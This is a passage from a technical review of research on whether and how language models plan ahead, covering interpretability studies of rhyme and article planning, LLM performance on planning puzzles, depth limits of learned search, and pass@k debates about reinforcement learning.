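In March 2025, Anthropic researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues provided causal evidence of planning ahead in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the researchers had expected the model to choose words one by one and look for a rhyme only at the end.

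The researchers broke the model's activations into features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The middle of the line changed to suit the new ending, since "starving" describes a rabbit but not a habit. The researchers could also make the model end the line with an unrelated word, such as "green", by inserting a feature for that word.

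This is much better evidence of planning than a successful probe. But as Maar, Paperno and colleagues point out in *What's the plan?* (2026), it consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment.

### Hanna and Ameisen's definition

Hanna and Ameisen turned the couplet experiment into a definition that researchers can apply to open models. A model that has received n tokens is planning if it has an internal representation of some token or concept t that meets two conditions:

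- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- **Backward planning:** the representation also causes the model to output a context that "licenses" t, meaning words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model receives "The capital of Texas" and continues "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

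The main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should complete with "an accountant". The article comes before the noun but depends on it. Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which call for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would get 77% of the articles right without any planning, so Hanna and Ameisen scored "a" and "an" separately.

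The study tested five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. When "a" was correct, all five models chose it more than 80% of the time, but the two smallest always wrote "a", even when "an" was correct. Accuracy on the "an" cases improved steadily through the middle sizes, and only the 14-billion-weight model exceeded 80%.

The smaller models might have failed because they didn't know the noun, so Hanna and Ameisen also tested them with arithmetic. If there were 5 dogs and 4 went away, the text should continue "Now there is 1". Small models worked out the right number, but it didn't affect the verb before it, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog".

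#### Finding the plan in a feature circuit

Each layer of a transformer contains a feed-forward block as well as attention heads. The block processes each position separately, and its internal numbers are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to get around this:

1. A transcoder is a separate network that learns to reproduce a block's output from its input. It does so through a large set of features (163,840 per layer for these models), almost all of which are zero on any given text.
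2. A researcher labels a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the tokens it makes more likely.
3. For a given sentence, an algorithm calculates how much each active feature directly raises or lowers later features and the possible next tokens. The resulting network of influences is a feature circuit.

The algorithm holds the attention patterns fixed, so a circuit shows how information moves between features but not why the model attended where it did.

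In the accountant sentence, the largest model had active features for "accountant" at the word "is". These activated other features that promote "accountant", which activated features that promote "an". Smaller models had similar planning features on some sentences even though they often chose the wrong article.

#### Removing and boosting the plan

A circuit diagram is a hypothesis about causes, so Hanna and Ameisen tested it by changing the features. When a model chose the right article, they set its planning features to zero, which made "an" less likely where "an" was correct and had almost no effect where "a" was correct. When a model chose the wrong article, they multiplied its planning features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Boosting also worked on the 4- and 8-billion-weight models, so they probably have the same mechanism in a weaker form. Boosting randomly chosen features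 didn't help.

The difference between the articles makes sense if "a" is the default and a plan matters only when it has to override the default. It also limits what the test can show, because a model that writes "a therapist" may have planned the noun or just used the more common article.

The "accountant" features influence the choice of "an" mostly through intermediate features that promote the article. Another possibility was that they promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could act only directly on the output. The effects were much weaker, and boosting the planning features now did harm as often as it helped.

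#### Is "an accountant" just one phrase?

A model might also store "an accountant" as a single phrase that spans more than one token. Writing "an" would then be the start of reciting the phrase and would involve no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that models also plan the verb in "there is 1 dog left", and it is much less plausible that they store that as a unit.

Their reply is reasonable, though "is 1" is still very short. Another of their experiments makes the objection less likely to be right. When they boosted the planning features in the middle of unrelated stories, models often wrote the planned noun but rarely put "a" or "an" before it. If the noun and article were stored as one phrase, we would expect them to appear together more often.

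The result depends on the task, however. In Spanish, where a model has to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun, no Qwen-3 model got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and the models had few planning features to test. Chinese uses measure words between numbers and nouns, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When Hanna and Ameisen swapped planning features between ten Chinese sentences, the measure word changed as expected in up to 52% of cases. They conclude that these models learn to plan for one kind of task at a time instead of acquiring a single planning mechanism.

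### Couplets under the stricter test

Choosing "an" before "accountant" requires the model to plan only one word ahead. Hanna and Ameisen therefore tried couplets, where a plan could shape a whole line. They collected 985 first lines and had each Qwen-3 model write a second line for each. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time.

The model's circuits mostly suggest that it improvises the rhyme. It begins the second line with little sign of a plan. Features that track the approaching end of the line then become active and cause the model to attend to the end of the first line. The model gets the sound it has to match from there and produces a rhyme.

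To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those of a different couplet. The 8- and 14-billion-weight models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which Hanna and Ameisen count as forward planning. The middle of the line often changed as well, but it may not have changed in a way that prepared for the new rhyme.

They removed the last word from the altered lines and from the original lines, then had the model complete both while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often for each. Without steering, it still completed the altered lines with the old rhyme nearly 60% of the time. These results showed little sign of backward planning, even in the largest model.

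They did find some planning over shorter distances. A few circuits contained features for a word such as "night" before the model wrote "in the night". Boosting such features in ordinary stories sometimes produced a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream". But even in the 14-billion-weight model, only about 10% of the outputs made sense and contained the target word, with the other wording adapted to suit it.

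#### A study that reached the opposite conclusion

Maar and colleagues use a similar definition, with forward and backward stages, but conclude that planning is universal in models with as few as 1 billion weights. They tested 23 models with up to 32 billion weights. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations over many first lines with each rhyme and added the difference between the averages to the activations at one token. This reliably changed the model's rhyme.

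In the test of backward planning, each model had to fill in the missing last word of a couplet's second line without seeing the first line. Every model supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line was leading towards the rhyme. Lines steered towards a new rhyme led to it nearly as often as ordinary lines led to theirs.

The two studies' results may conflict partly because their interventions differed. Hanna and Ameisen say that their rule for finding rhyme features missed many of them, so their steering may have been too weak to reshape a line. Maar and colleagues usually had to steer at the last word of the first line, in the early layers, where the model is still identifying that word, so their intervention was close to changing the word in the prompt. Their result shows that models write lines to suit a rhyme, but it doesn't clearly show that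 models represent a *future* word rather than retaining the word they have to rhyme with. The same doubt applies to Hanna and Ameisen's evidence of forward planning in couplets.

Steering at the line break is more informative because there is no rhyming word there to alter. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared what a probe can read at that point with what the model uses. In the largest Qwen3, Llama-3 and Gemma-3 models, probes predicted the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the words that followed. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a prompt that called for a different rhyme.

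In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion weights, this changed the rhyme 63% of the time at the most effective layer. It had almost no effect in the other 13 models, even Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large. Those models went back to the original rhyming word when the rhyme was due. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with a plausible range of 48% to 78%, but even the low end is far above the other models.

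Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so they didn't test backward planning. Maar and colleagues tested it and found that steering Gemma-3-27B at the line break also produced lines that led up to the new rhyme. They found a similar effect at the line break in one other model, Gemma 2 9B. Based on the two studies, Gemma-3-27B is the best open counterpart to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, completes the carrot couplet by improvising. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave it the same first line, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a feature that promoted "habit" in advance. Suppressing the feature also had to change the next word and the words in between, and remove "habit" from the line. They found no such feature. The features for "habit" had an effect only when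 the model was about to write that word, so two models can write equally acceptable couplets by different methods.

Here is how the main results fare when planning requires both conditions:

| Result | Causes the later word? | Causes words that prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Later tokens in GPT-J-6B (Pal and colleagues) | Not shown | Not shown |
| Topic of the next paragraph (Pochinkov) | Not shown | Not shown |
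| Animal in the next sentence (Dong and colleagues) | Rarely, when retested | Unlikely |
| Rhyme at the line break, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B (Ma and Rui) | No | No |
| Rhyme at the line break, Gemma-3-27B (Ma and Rui; Maar and colleagues) | Yes | Yes |
| "Rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, in a few examples |
| "Accountant" in Qwen-3 14B (Hanna and Ameisen) | Yes | Yes, where "an" is needed |
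| Couplets in Qwen-3 14B (Hanna and Ameisen) | Often | Little sign |

"Not shown" doesn't mean that the model wasn't planning. Nobody has run the intervention that would settle it.

### Where the ability comes from

Some of this planning is present before post-training. Hanna and Ameisen compared base and instruction-tuned Qwen-3 models, and the base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an". The tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are", perhaps because instruction tuning includes a lot of mathematics. The effect of post-training therefore depends on the task used to detect planning.

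Nainani and colleagues reached a similar view from short programming problems. They took 60 problems that the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B could solve, and classified the model as planning on 13 of them and improvising on 11. The base model solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems.

In one failure, the base model had to write a formula containing the factor (n + 2). Some of its features promoted the "2" in advance, but others promoted a minus sign that belonged to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the base model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but doesn't create the ability to plan. The example fits this conclusion well, but there were only 13 problems, and the researchers selected ones the tuned model had solved, which puts the base model at a disadvantage.

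The ordinary pretraining objective can explain planning for "an accountant". A model that anticipates "accountant" predicts "an" better, so training rewards the plan immediately. The reward is much weaker for couplets, because knowing the rhyme rarely makes the first few words of a line much easier to predict.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest another reason why pretraining may discourage long plans. The model always sees the correct earlier tokens, even when it would have written different ones. If it wrongly favours "a", it still sees "an" at the next step, so it never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, including its mistakes, which may encourage it to plan more. Nobody has tested this explanation on their tasks.

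Rofin and colleagues traced features to different parts of the training signal by dividing the gradient into a part that rewards a feature for helping predict the next token, a part that rewards it for helping predict later tokens, and a part that comes from using the same weights at other positions. In small models trained on children's stories, blocking the reward for helping with later tokens raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but the models learned simple grammar about as well as before. Some preparation evidently helps a model write a coherent story.

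They couldn't retrain a large model this way, so they estimated the balance in the finished Gemma 2 2B. The features that best predicted tokens up to five places ahead tended to be those that mainly affect the *next* token, which supports the breadcrumbs explanation. But this result is about predicting later tokens, and it can't rule out a rarer mechanism that plans a particular word.

The training task also affects how far ahead a model's activations carry information about its output. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained on text from an artificial grammar mostly carried information about the next few tokens, whereas those trained on artificial path-finding data carried information about much later ones. This measure, too, detects information without showing whether it affects the model's output.

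None of these studies shows when planning appears during training. Hanna and Ameisen's title says that planning "emerges with scale", meaning model size. They compared five finished models, and a 14-billion-weight model halfway through training might not resemble a finished model with 4 billion. They also tested only one model of each size, so differences between seeds could explain some of the pattern.

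No published study appears to have followed planning features through the checkpoints of a single training run. Rofin and colleagues came closest by following the training signal for a feature, though that feature tracks position within a story rather than a plan to write a particular word. Partway through training, the feature's usefulness for later tokens began to contribute to its growth.

Researchers already have most of what they would need for such a study. They could score "a" and "an" at each checkpoint without transcoders to see when the behaviour appears. The model would have to be fairly large, since Qwen-3 models with fewer than 4 billion weights always chose "a". IFM's open models are large enough and come with intermediate checkpoints. To establish when planning began, researchers would also have to suppress and boost the planned word at checkpoints before and after the behaviour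 appears. A probe alone could date planning much too early, because a model may contain information about a coming word long before it learns to use that information to choose the words leading up to it.

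## Solving planning puzzles

In most artificial intelligence research, planning means something more explicit than writing towards a rhyme. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) defines it as finding a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into one that satisfies a goal. A program can check whether a sequence works, so success is easy to score, but it is harder to tell which successes required any planning.

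### States, actions and search depth

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three towers of numbered blocks on a table. From top to bottom, the towers are 1-7-4-2, 6-3 and 5-8. Suppose the goal is to put block 4 on top of block 3.

The state is the arrangement of the blocks at a given moment. An action is a permitted change to the state, such as lifting the top block of a tower or putting down the block in hand. The goal is a condition that the final state must meet, and a plan is a sequence of actions that achieves the goal.

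The shortest plan here has eight actions. Blocks 6, 1 and 7 are in the way, and it takes two actions to move each of them to the table. Moving block 4 onto block 3 takes two more. Bohnet and colleagues give a formula for puzzles in which the n blocks of the target tower start in different towers and the lowest is already on the table:

shortest plan = Σ 2 · depth(b) + 2(n − 1)

The sum runs over the blocks of the target tower, and depth(b) is the number of blocks on top of b at the start. In the example, this gives 2 + 4 + 2 = 8.

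Such a simple formula exists because these puzzles have a routine solution, which is to uncover the blocks you need and then build from the bottom up. In Sokoban, by contrast, some mistakes can't be undone. The player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box pushed into the wrong corner stays there. The level may become unsolvable many moves before this is obvious.

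The search depth is the number of steps a solver has to look ahead to choose the right next action. It can be much smaller than the length of the plan. If there is only one way to go, the search depth is one, however far away the goal is.

### A test with long plans and no search

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) simplifies Sokoban to separate long-range planning from keeping track of a complicated board. Each puzzle is a corridor one square wide and 5 to 100 squares long, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. A model has to write out every move in advance, and its answer counts only if it matches the shortest solution exactly.

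Monti and colleagues tested three reasoning models, DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss 120B. Accuracy declined when the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and it collapsed in the longest corridors. They suggest that this reflects a fundamental limit on the models' ability to plan ahead.

The corridors require long plans but no real search, because the right move is always the same. The model only has to work out how many times to write it. Monti and colleagues think most of the errors came from miscounting.

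Another of their experiments supports this. They gave GPT-5-mini a conventional planning program, so the model only had to describe the corridor. Accuracy improved only modestly. In many of the failures, the program returned a plan that went in the right direction but stopped short, because the model had described the wrong corridor. A planning deficit can't explain these errors, because the program did the planning.

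Counting is what Millière and Rathkopf would call an auxiliary demand. Monti and colleagues suggest numbering the squares in future work, which could test for this demand. If accuracy then recovered, the 25-move limit would reflect difficulty counting characters in a row.

### What newer models can do

The limit doesn't hold for planning puzzles in general. Corrêa and colleagues gave language models 360 new puzzles of eight kinds, based on an international planning competition. The models could reason in writing but had no tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best conventional planner solved 234. Several of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729.

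Sokoban was one of the models' weaker puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 Sokoban levels, compared with 22 for the best conventional planner.

Some of the long plans probably required little search. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it often solved block puzzles by moving every block to the table and rebuilding from there. Bohnet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plan for puzzles with more than 100 target blocks. They then put two target blocks in each tower, which makes the usual routine inefficient. The model still solved about 58% of the puzzles, but the share it solved in the fewest moves fell from 21% to 10%.

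*Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) examines where Sokoban attempts go wrong. It tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 225 levels with one to three boxes, and used separate tests for reading the board, predicting the effect of one move and tracking the player over many moves. With the board in text form, the models predicted single moves correctly at least 98% of the time. When they had to give the whole plan at once, GPT-6.1 solved 66% of the levels and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 80%. These rates rose to 85% and 84% when the models saw the board again after every few moves.

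Zhang and colleagues conclude that planning is what limits these two models. Their rule assigns this diagnosis by elimination, to any model that passes the other checks. But they also found that, of 140 failures in which the model kept seeing the board, 131 ended with a push that made the level unsolvable. One would expect such mistakes from a model that can follow the rules but doesn't look far enough ahead.

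They also tried to teach planning directly by training an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, on a solver program's solutions to 8,000 levels. The model got better at predicting the solutions, but its success rate on text levels fell from 32% to 19%.

### Is reasoning a kind of planning?

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that better step-by-step reasoning won't solve problems like these, because reasoning and planning are different things. They describe a reasoning model as one that gives each available action a score, û, and takes the action with the highest:

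π(s) = argmax û(s, a), over the actions a available in state s

They call this a step-wise greedy policy. Planning, in their view, has three requirements:

1. The agent evaluates future states by working out where each action would lead.
2. It passes value backward, so that what it finds there affects its choice of first action.
3. It limits its commitment by taking one action and then planning again.

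They support the distinction with a proof. For any score that ranks action A above action B, one can construct a world in which A leads to nothing and B leads to an arbitrarily large reward. The greedy agent takes A and gets nothing. Keeping several candidate sequences doesn't reliably help if the agent ranks them by the same scores. But they also construct worlds in which looking just one step ahead is enough to find the best path.

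The proof is correct, but only because Wang and colleagues don't assume that the score û(s, a) reflects later rewards. If it were the best total reward available after taking action a, choosing the highest score would be the optimal policy. An agent that looks ahead will also choose wrongly if the large reward is one step beyond the last state it examines and a small reward is closer. So the proof shows that an agent needs information about the future, which nobody disputes, but it doesn't show that a reasoning language model lacks that information.

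Their experiments are more informative. Llama 3.1 8B had to answer questions by following several links through a network of facts. The model and its scores were the same throughout, but when the agent chose greedily, accuracy fell quickly as the number of links grew. When it looked ahead, accuracy fell more slowly. When the researchers forced the right first step, all the methods did equally well. This is good evidence that greedy choices cause early mistakes that the agent can't undo.

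But the researchers imposed the greedy rule on the model rather than finding that models reason this way on their own. A model that writes "pushing this box left would trap it, so I'll go round" has evaluated a future state and changed its next move as a result. Corrêa and colleagues' models also had no outside search program, and they solved hundreds of puzzles. The claim that reasoning can't be planning therefore rests mostly on how Wang and colleagues define reasoning. Their three requirements are still useful things to look for in a system that seems to plan.

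### How deep a plan can training discover?

Nobody outside Google and OpenAI knows which puzzles Gemini and GPT-5 were trained on, so the models' successes are weak evidence of where the ability came from. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) controlled the training to test whether a model can discover how to plan without writing out intermediate steps when training rewards only the final answer.

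The puzzle is a star graph, which has a central point and k branches, each a chain of m further points. The model receives the links in random order, together with the centre and the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model can't find the answer from the links near it. Each model trained on graphs of a single depth, m, so it could not learn easy cases before harder ones.

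Chance accuracy is 1/k, so Xu and colleagues rescaled the scores:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill of 0 means guessing, and 1 means perfect performance. A model counted as planning at depth m if it did significantly better than chance for at least one of five values of k (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10).

A small transformer with 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch, reached depth 3. The best fine-tuned models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, reached depth 5. During training, a model first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which is no better than guessing. Its accuracy then either jumped to near-perfect or never improved.

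These ceilings depend partly on the rule "at least one value of k". The published scores also show what happens if a model has to succeed for all five:

| Model | Deepest level, at least one k | Deepest level, every k |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 3 | None |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 |

The stricter rule lowers four of the six results. Some failures are also odd. At depth 5, GPT-4o was nearly perfect with 2, 3, 5 and 10 branches but no better than chance with 4, which difficulty alone can't explain. Discovery may depend partly on luck, as it did for copying in small Pythia models. Training each model several times with different seeds would help to settle this.

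The small transformer also trained on far more examples (100,000) than the 32-billion-weight models (2,000) or GPT-4o (100). More data didn't help the open models, so Xu and colleagues think it is unlikely to raise the ceiling much, though they can't rule that out for GPT-4o.

#### Discovering a method and carrying it out

After training on problems of depth 5, models could solve some problems up to depth 8, while models trained directly on depth 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing. So the networks could carry out an eight-step search, but training on eight-step problems didn't teach them to do it.

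GPT-5.4 also reached depth 7 when given examples in its prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. Xu and colleagues couldn't fine-tune it, so its result shows what it could already do rather than what it would learn from training on this task.

Theory also suggests that a network's size and design don't tell us what training will find. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that a transformer with L layers can look ahead 1 + 2^(L−3) steps. For eight layers that is 33 steps, while Xu and colleagues' eight-layer network learned to look ahead three. The comparison is loose, because the proof lets every position attend to the whole input, while Xu and colleagues' network could attend only to earlier tokens.

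A different training signal can help. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the route from the target back to the centre, and the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 updates. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that training a model to predict two tokens at once instead of one leads it to work backwards from the goal on star graphs. Both signals carry information about the steps between the first point and the last.

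### Starting with easier problems

*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up to a Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026) gave models the easy cases that Xu and colleagues withheld. The problems are short proofs with invented words, such as "Alice is zorbi" and "If Alice is zorbi, then Alice is …". The model has to name the next step towards a given conclusion without writing any reasoning first. A problem's difficulty is its lookahead, the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right next step from a wrong one.

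The curriculum is divided into stages. Each stage includes problems with every lookahead from 1 to a maximum, L, which increases when the model gets 98% of recent problems right. The number of invented words increases with L. For comparison, other models trained on the full range of problems from the start.

Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on problems with lookaheads up to 256 when trained with the curriculum, but levelled off at about 45% without it. The 98% is an average over all lookaheads from 1 to 256, so a model could fail every problem at the five deepest levels and still score that high. Even so, the model solved problems far beyond the depth of 5 that Xu and colleagues' best fine-tuned models discovered.

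The order of the problems can't explain most of that gap. When the maximum was 128 or less, the models without a curriculum also reached 98%, and they needed only 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation. They too were trained on both shallow and deep problems. Including some shallow problems may therefore matter more than putting them first. The two studies also differ in their puzzles and in how much training the models received, so confirming this would require training Huang and colleagues' models on a single depth.

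#### The fitted ceilings

Progress slowed as training went on. Huang and colleagues fitted this curve to the lookahead a model had reached after an amount of computation C:

L = L_max · (1 − exp(−(C/C₀)^q))

L_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, and C₀ and q set how quickly it gets there. These are the results when L rose by one at each stage:

| Model | Lookahead reached | Fitted ceiling |
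|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 46 | 51 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 75 | 82 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 133 | 235 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 244 | 324 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, from random weights | 61 | 120 |

The ceiling is most believable for Pythia 1.4B, whose last five stages took about 42% of its computation. For Pythia 2.8B, a curve with no ceiling predicted the time needed for later stages equally well. The limits depend on the training procedure as well as the model. When L rose by 64 at a time, Qwen3-0.6B got stuck at 128, but with steps of 8 it reached 256.

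#### What pretraining contributes

Huang and colleagues also gave the same curriculum to Pythia 1.4B checkpoints from different points in pretraining. This is close to the check suggested earlier for whether extra training elicits a skill or teaches it. With equal computation, the checkpoints from steps 1,000 and 10,000 both reached a lookahead of 27, and the one from step 100,000 reached 57. The step 100,000 checkpoint needed about a ninth as much computation as the step 1,000 checkpoint to reach a lookahead of 24.

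Something the model learned between steps 10,000 and 100,000 therefore made deep lookahead much easier to acquire, though the experiment doesn't show what it was. The experiment also doesn't show that the later checkpoint could already search deeply, since it still needed a lot of training. Neither the curriculum nor pretraining alone explains how the model learned deep lookahead.

It is also unclear how general the new skill is. On 11 of 14 reasoning benchmarks, a larger Qwen model trained with the curriculum beat a copy trained without it. But a third copy, trained only on ordinary instructions, beat the curriculum model on six of the 14. Each version comes from a single training run.

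### Plans inside a game-playing network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for a plan inside a network that plays Sokoban and then changed the plan, which none of the experiments above did. The network isn't a language model. It learned from rewards over 250 million moves, and its designers gave it neither a search algorithm nor a model of how the game works. They did give it a layout that matches the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer, and three rounds of internal computation before every move.

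Bush and colleagues say that an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They looked for evidence of each.

#### Reading the plan

They trained linear probes to predict, from the network's numbers for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto that square, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

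The routes developed as the network computed. Some grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, and several often grew at once. In some examples the network started planning a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the decoded plans became more accurate.

#### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They used the directions the probes had learned to change the network's internal numbers so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned.

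When the researchers changed the player's route, the network solved the level the long way in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. Random changes of similar size had this effect about 30% of the time. Changing a box's route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes. Most studies of rhyme planning lack this kind of evidence. Evaluation is the least well supported of the three parts, since the evidence for it consists of examples where the network appears to reject a bad route.

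#### Following the plan through training

To see when planning arose, they tested a checkpoint after every million moves for the first 50 million. At each checkpoint, they measured how well probes could read the network's plan and how many extra levels the network solved when given five moves' worth of thinking time. Both measures rose together, but the network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once probes could read its plans fairly well.

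This fits the view that the plans make the extra time useful. Another possible explanation is that the probes predict what the player will do later, and a competent player may be more predictable than one that wanders about. Bush and colleagues changed the plans only in the fully trained network. Making the same changes at the early checkpoints would show when the plans began to control the moves.

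### Four meanings of "planning arose"

These studies would give different answers to the question of when a model learned to plan, even if they had all examined the same one:

| Study | Evidence of planning | What "planning arose" means |
|---|---|---|
| Corrêa and colleagues | A valid plan, by any method | A newer model solves puzzles an older one couldn't |
| Xu and colleagues | A first step chosen better than chance, with no written reasoning | Training on one depth found a method that works at that depth |
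| Huang and colleagues | 98% of next steps right over a range of depths | The model completed another stage of the curriculum |
| Bush and colleagues | Internal plans that control later moves | Readable plans and a benefit from extra time appeared together |

By the first standard, planning in OpenAI's models arose mostly between GPT-4.1, which solved 20 of the 360 puzzles, and GPT-5, which solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training in reasoning is the likely cause. But the two models differ in many other ways, and GPT-5 could write out a long search before answering. A test that allowed no written reasoning might show a much smaller change.

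The star graphs raise a different doubt, about whether following a single route counts as planning. Attention patterns in Xu and colleagues' small network suggest that it starts at the target and follows the links back to the centre. This takes several steps, but each step has only one link to follow, so the network never has to compare routes. Each step resembles the lookup that an induction head performs when it copies a pattern. Xu and colleagues left out depth 2 because a model could solve it with one such lookup. Their network learned to plan at depth 3 if planning only requires using a distant goal to choose the next step. But Bush and colleagues' definition also requires weighing alternatives, and under that definition the network may have learned only to repeat a lookup.

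## Mathematical reasoning and tool use after reinforcement learning

Training in reasoning is the most likely cause of GPT-5's large lead over GPT-4.1 on planning puzzles. A common form of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards the correct ones. This often raises scores a lot. Researchers disagree about whether it teaches a model new ways of reasoning or just makes the model use its existing ones more often.

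Much of the disagreement is about what it means to say that a base model "already had" an ability. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, and after training it succeeds nearly every time. Someone who needs a dependable assistant would say it has gained an ability, while someone asking whether the base model could produce the solution at all would say it has only become more consistent.

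### Counting attempts

The usual way to measure this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in 1% of samples has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@64 of about 47%. The number of attempts makes an enormous difference when successes are rare:

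| Success rate per attempt | pass@8 | pass@64 | pass@1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 64% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n are all wrong. Researchers then average the result over a set of problems. If k equals n, a problem simply scores 1 when any sample succeeded and 0 when none did.

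### Giving the base model more attempts

The current dispute began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with reinforcement-trained versions on mathematics and programming. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the base models did better with hundreds of attempts. The base model could also solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem, there were at most 1% of problems that only the trained model solved. The researchers concluded that the training added no reasoning that the base model couldn't already produce.

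Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen because training can raise the success rate on some problems and lower it on others. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 30% of samples and another in 5%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from 17.5% to 45%, while average pass@64 falls from 98% to 53%.

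*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) seems to support Yue and colleagues very strongly. It reports 29 school-level word problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when it was sampled 64 times on each.

But "got wrong" here means that the base model failed when it always chose the most likely next token. When it sampled its answers, it solved these problems 23.5% of the time on average, so they were not very hard for it. Its average pass@k implies that it would solve about 7 of the 29 problems with one attempt at each, 17 with four and 26 with sixteen. Training could therefore have "created" 22, 12, 3 or 0 capabilities, depending on the number of attempts allowed. The study is good evidence that training made existing solutions more frequent on these problems,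 but it provides little evidence about problems that the base model solves once in ten thousand attempts.

Some of the gain in such studies comes from formatting rather than reasoning. In another experiment, Du and colleagues marked answers both strictly, requiring the format used in training, and leniently, ignoring format. Without training the base model, they strengthened a few features in its activations, mostly ones related to layout. Strict accuracy rose from 5% to 19%, about as high as after reinforcement learning, while lenient accuracy changed only modestly. When they continued reinforcement learning for another 2,000 steps, however, lenient accuracy rose from 30% to 41%, which they interpret as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

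#### Twenty trained models

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, checked the claim on a larger scale, with 20 publicly released models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Yang compared each with the model it started from, which already wrote out long reasoning before answering. Every model had eight attempts at each physics or mathematics problem, with a limit on the length of its output. Yang divided the change in pass@1 into three parts:

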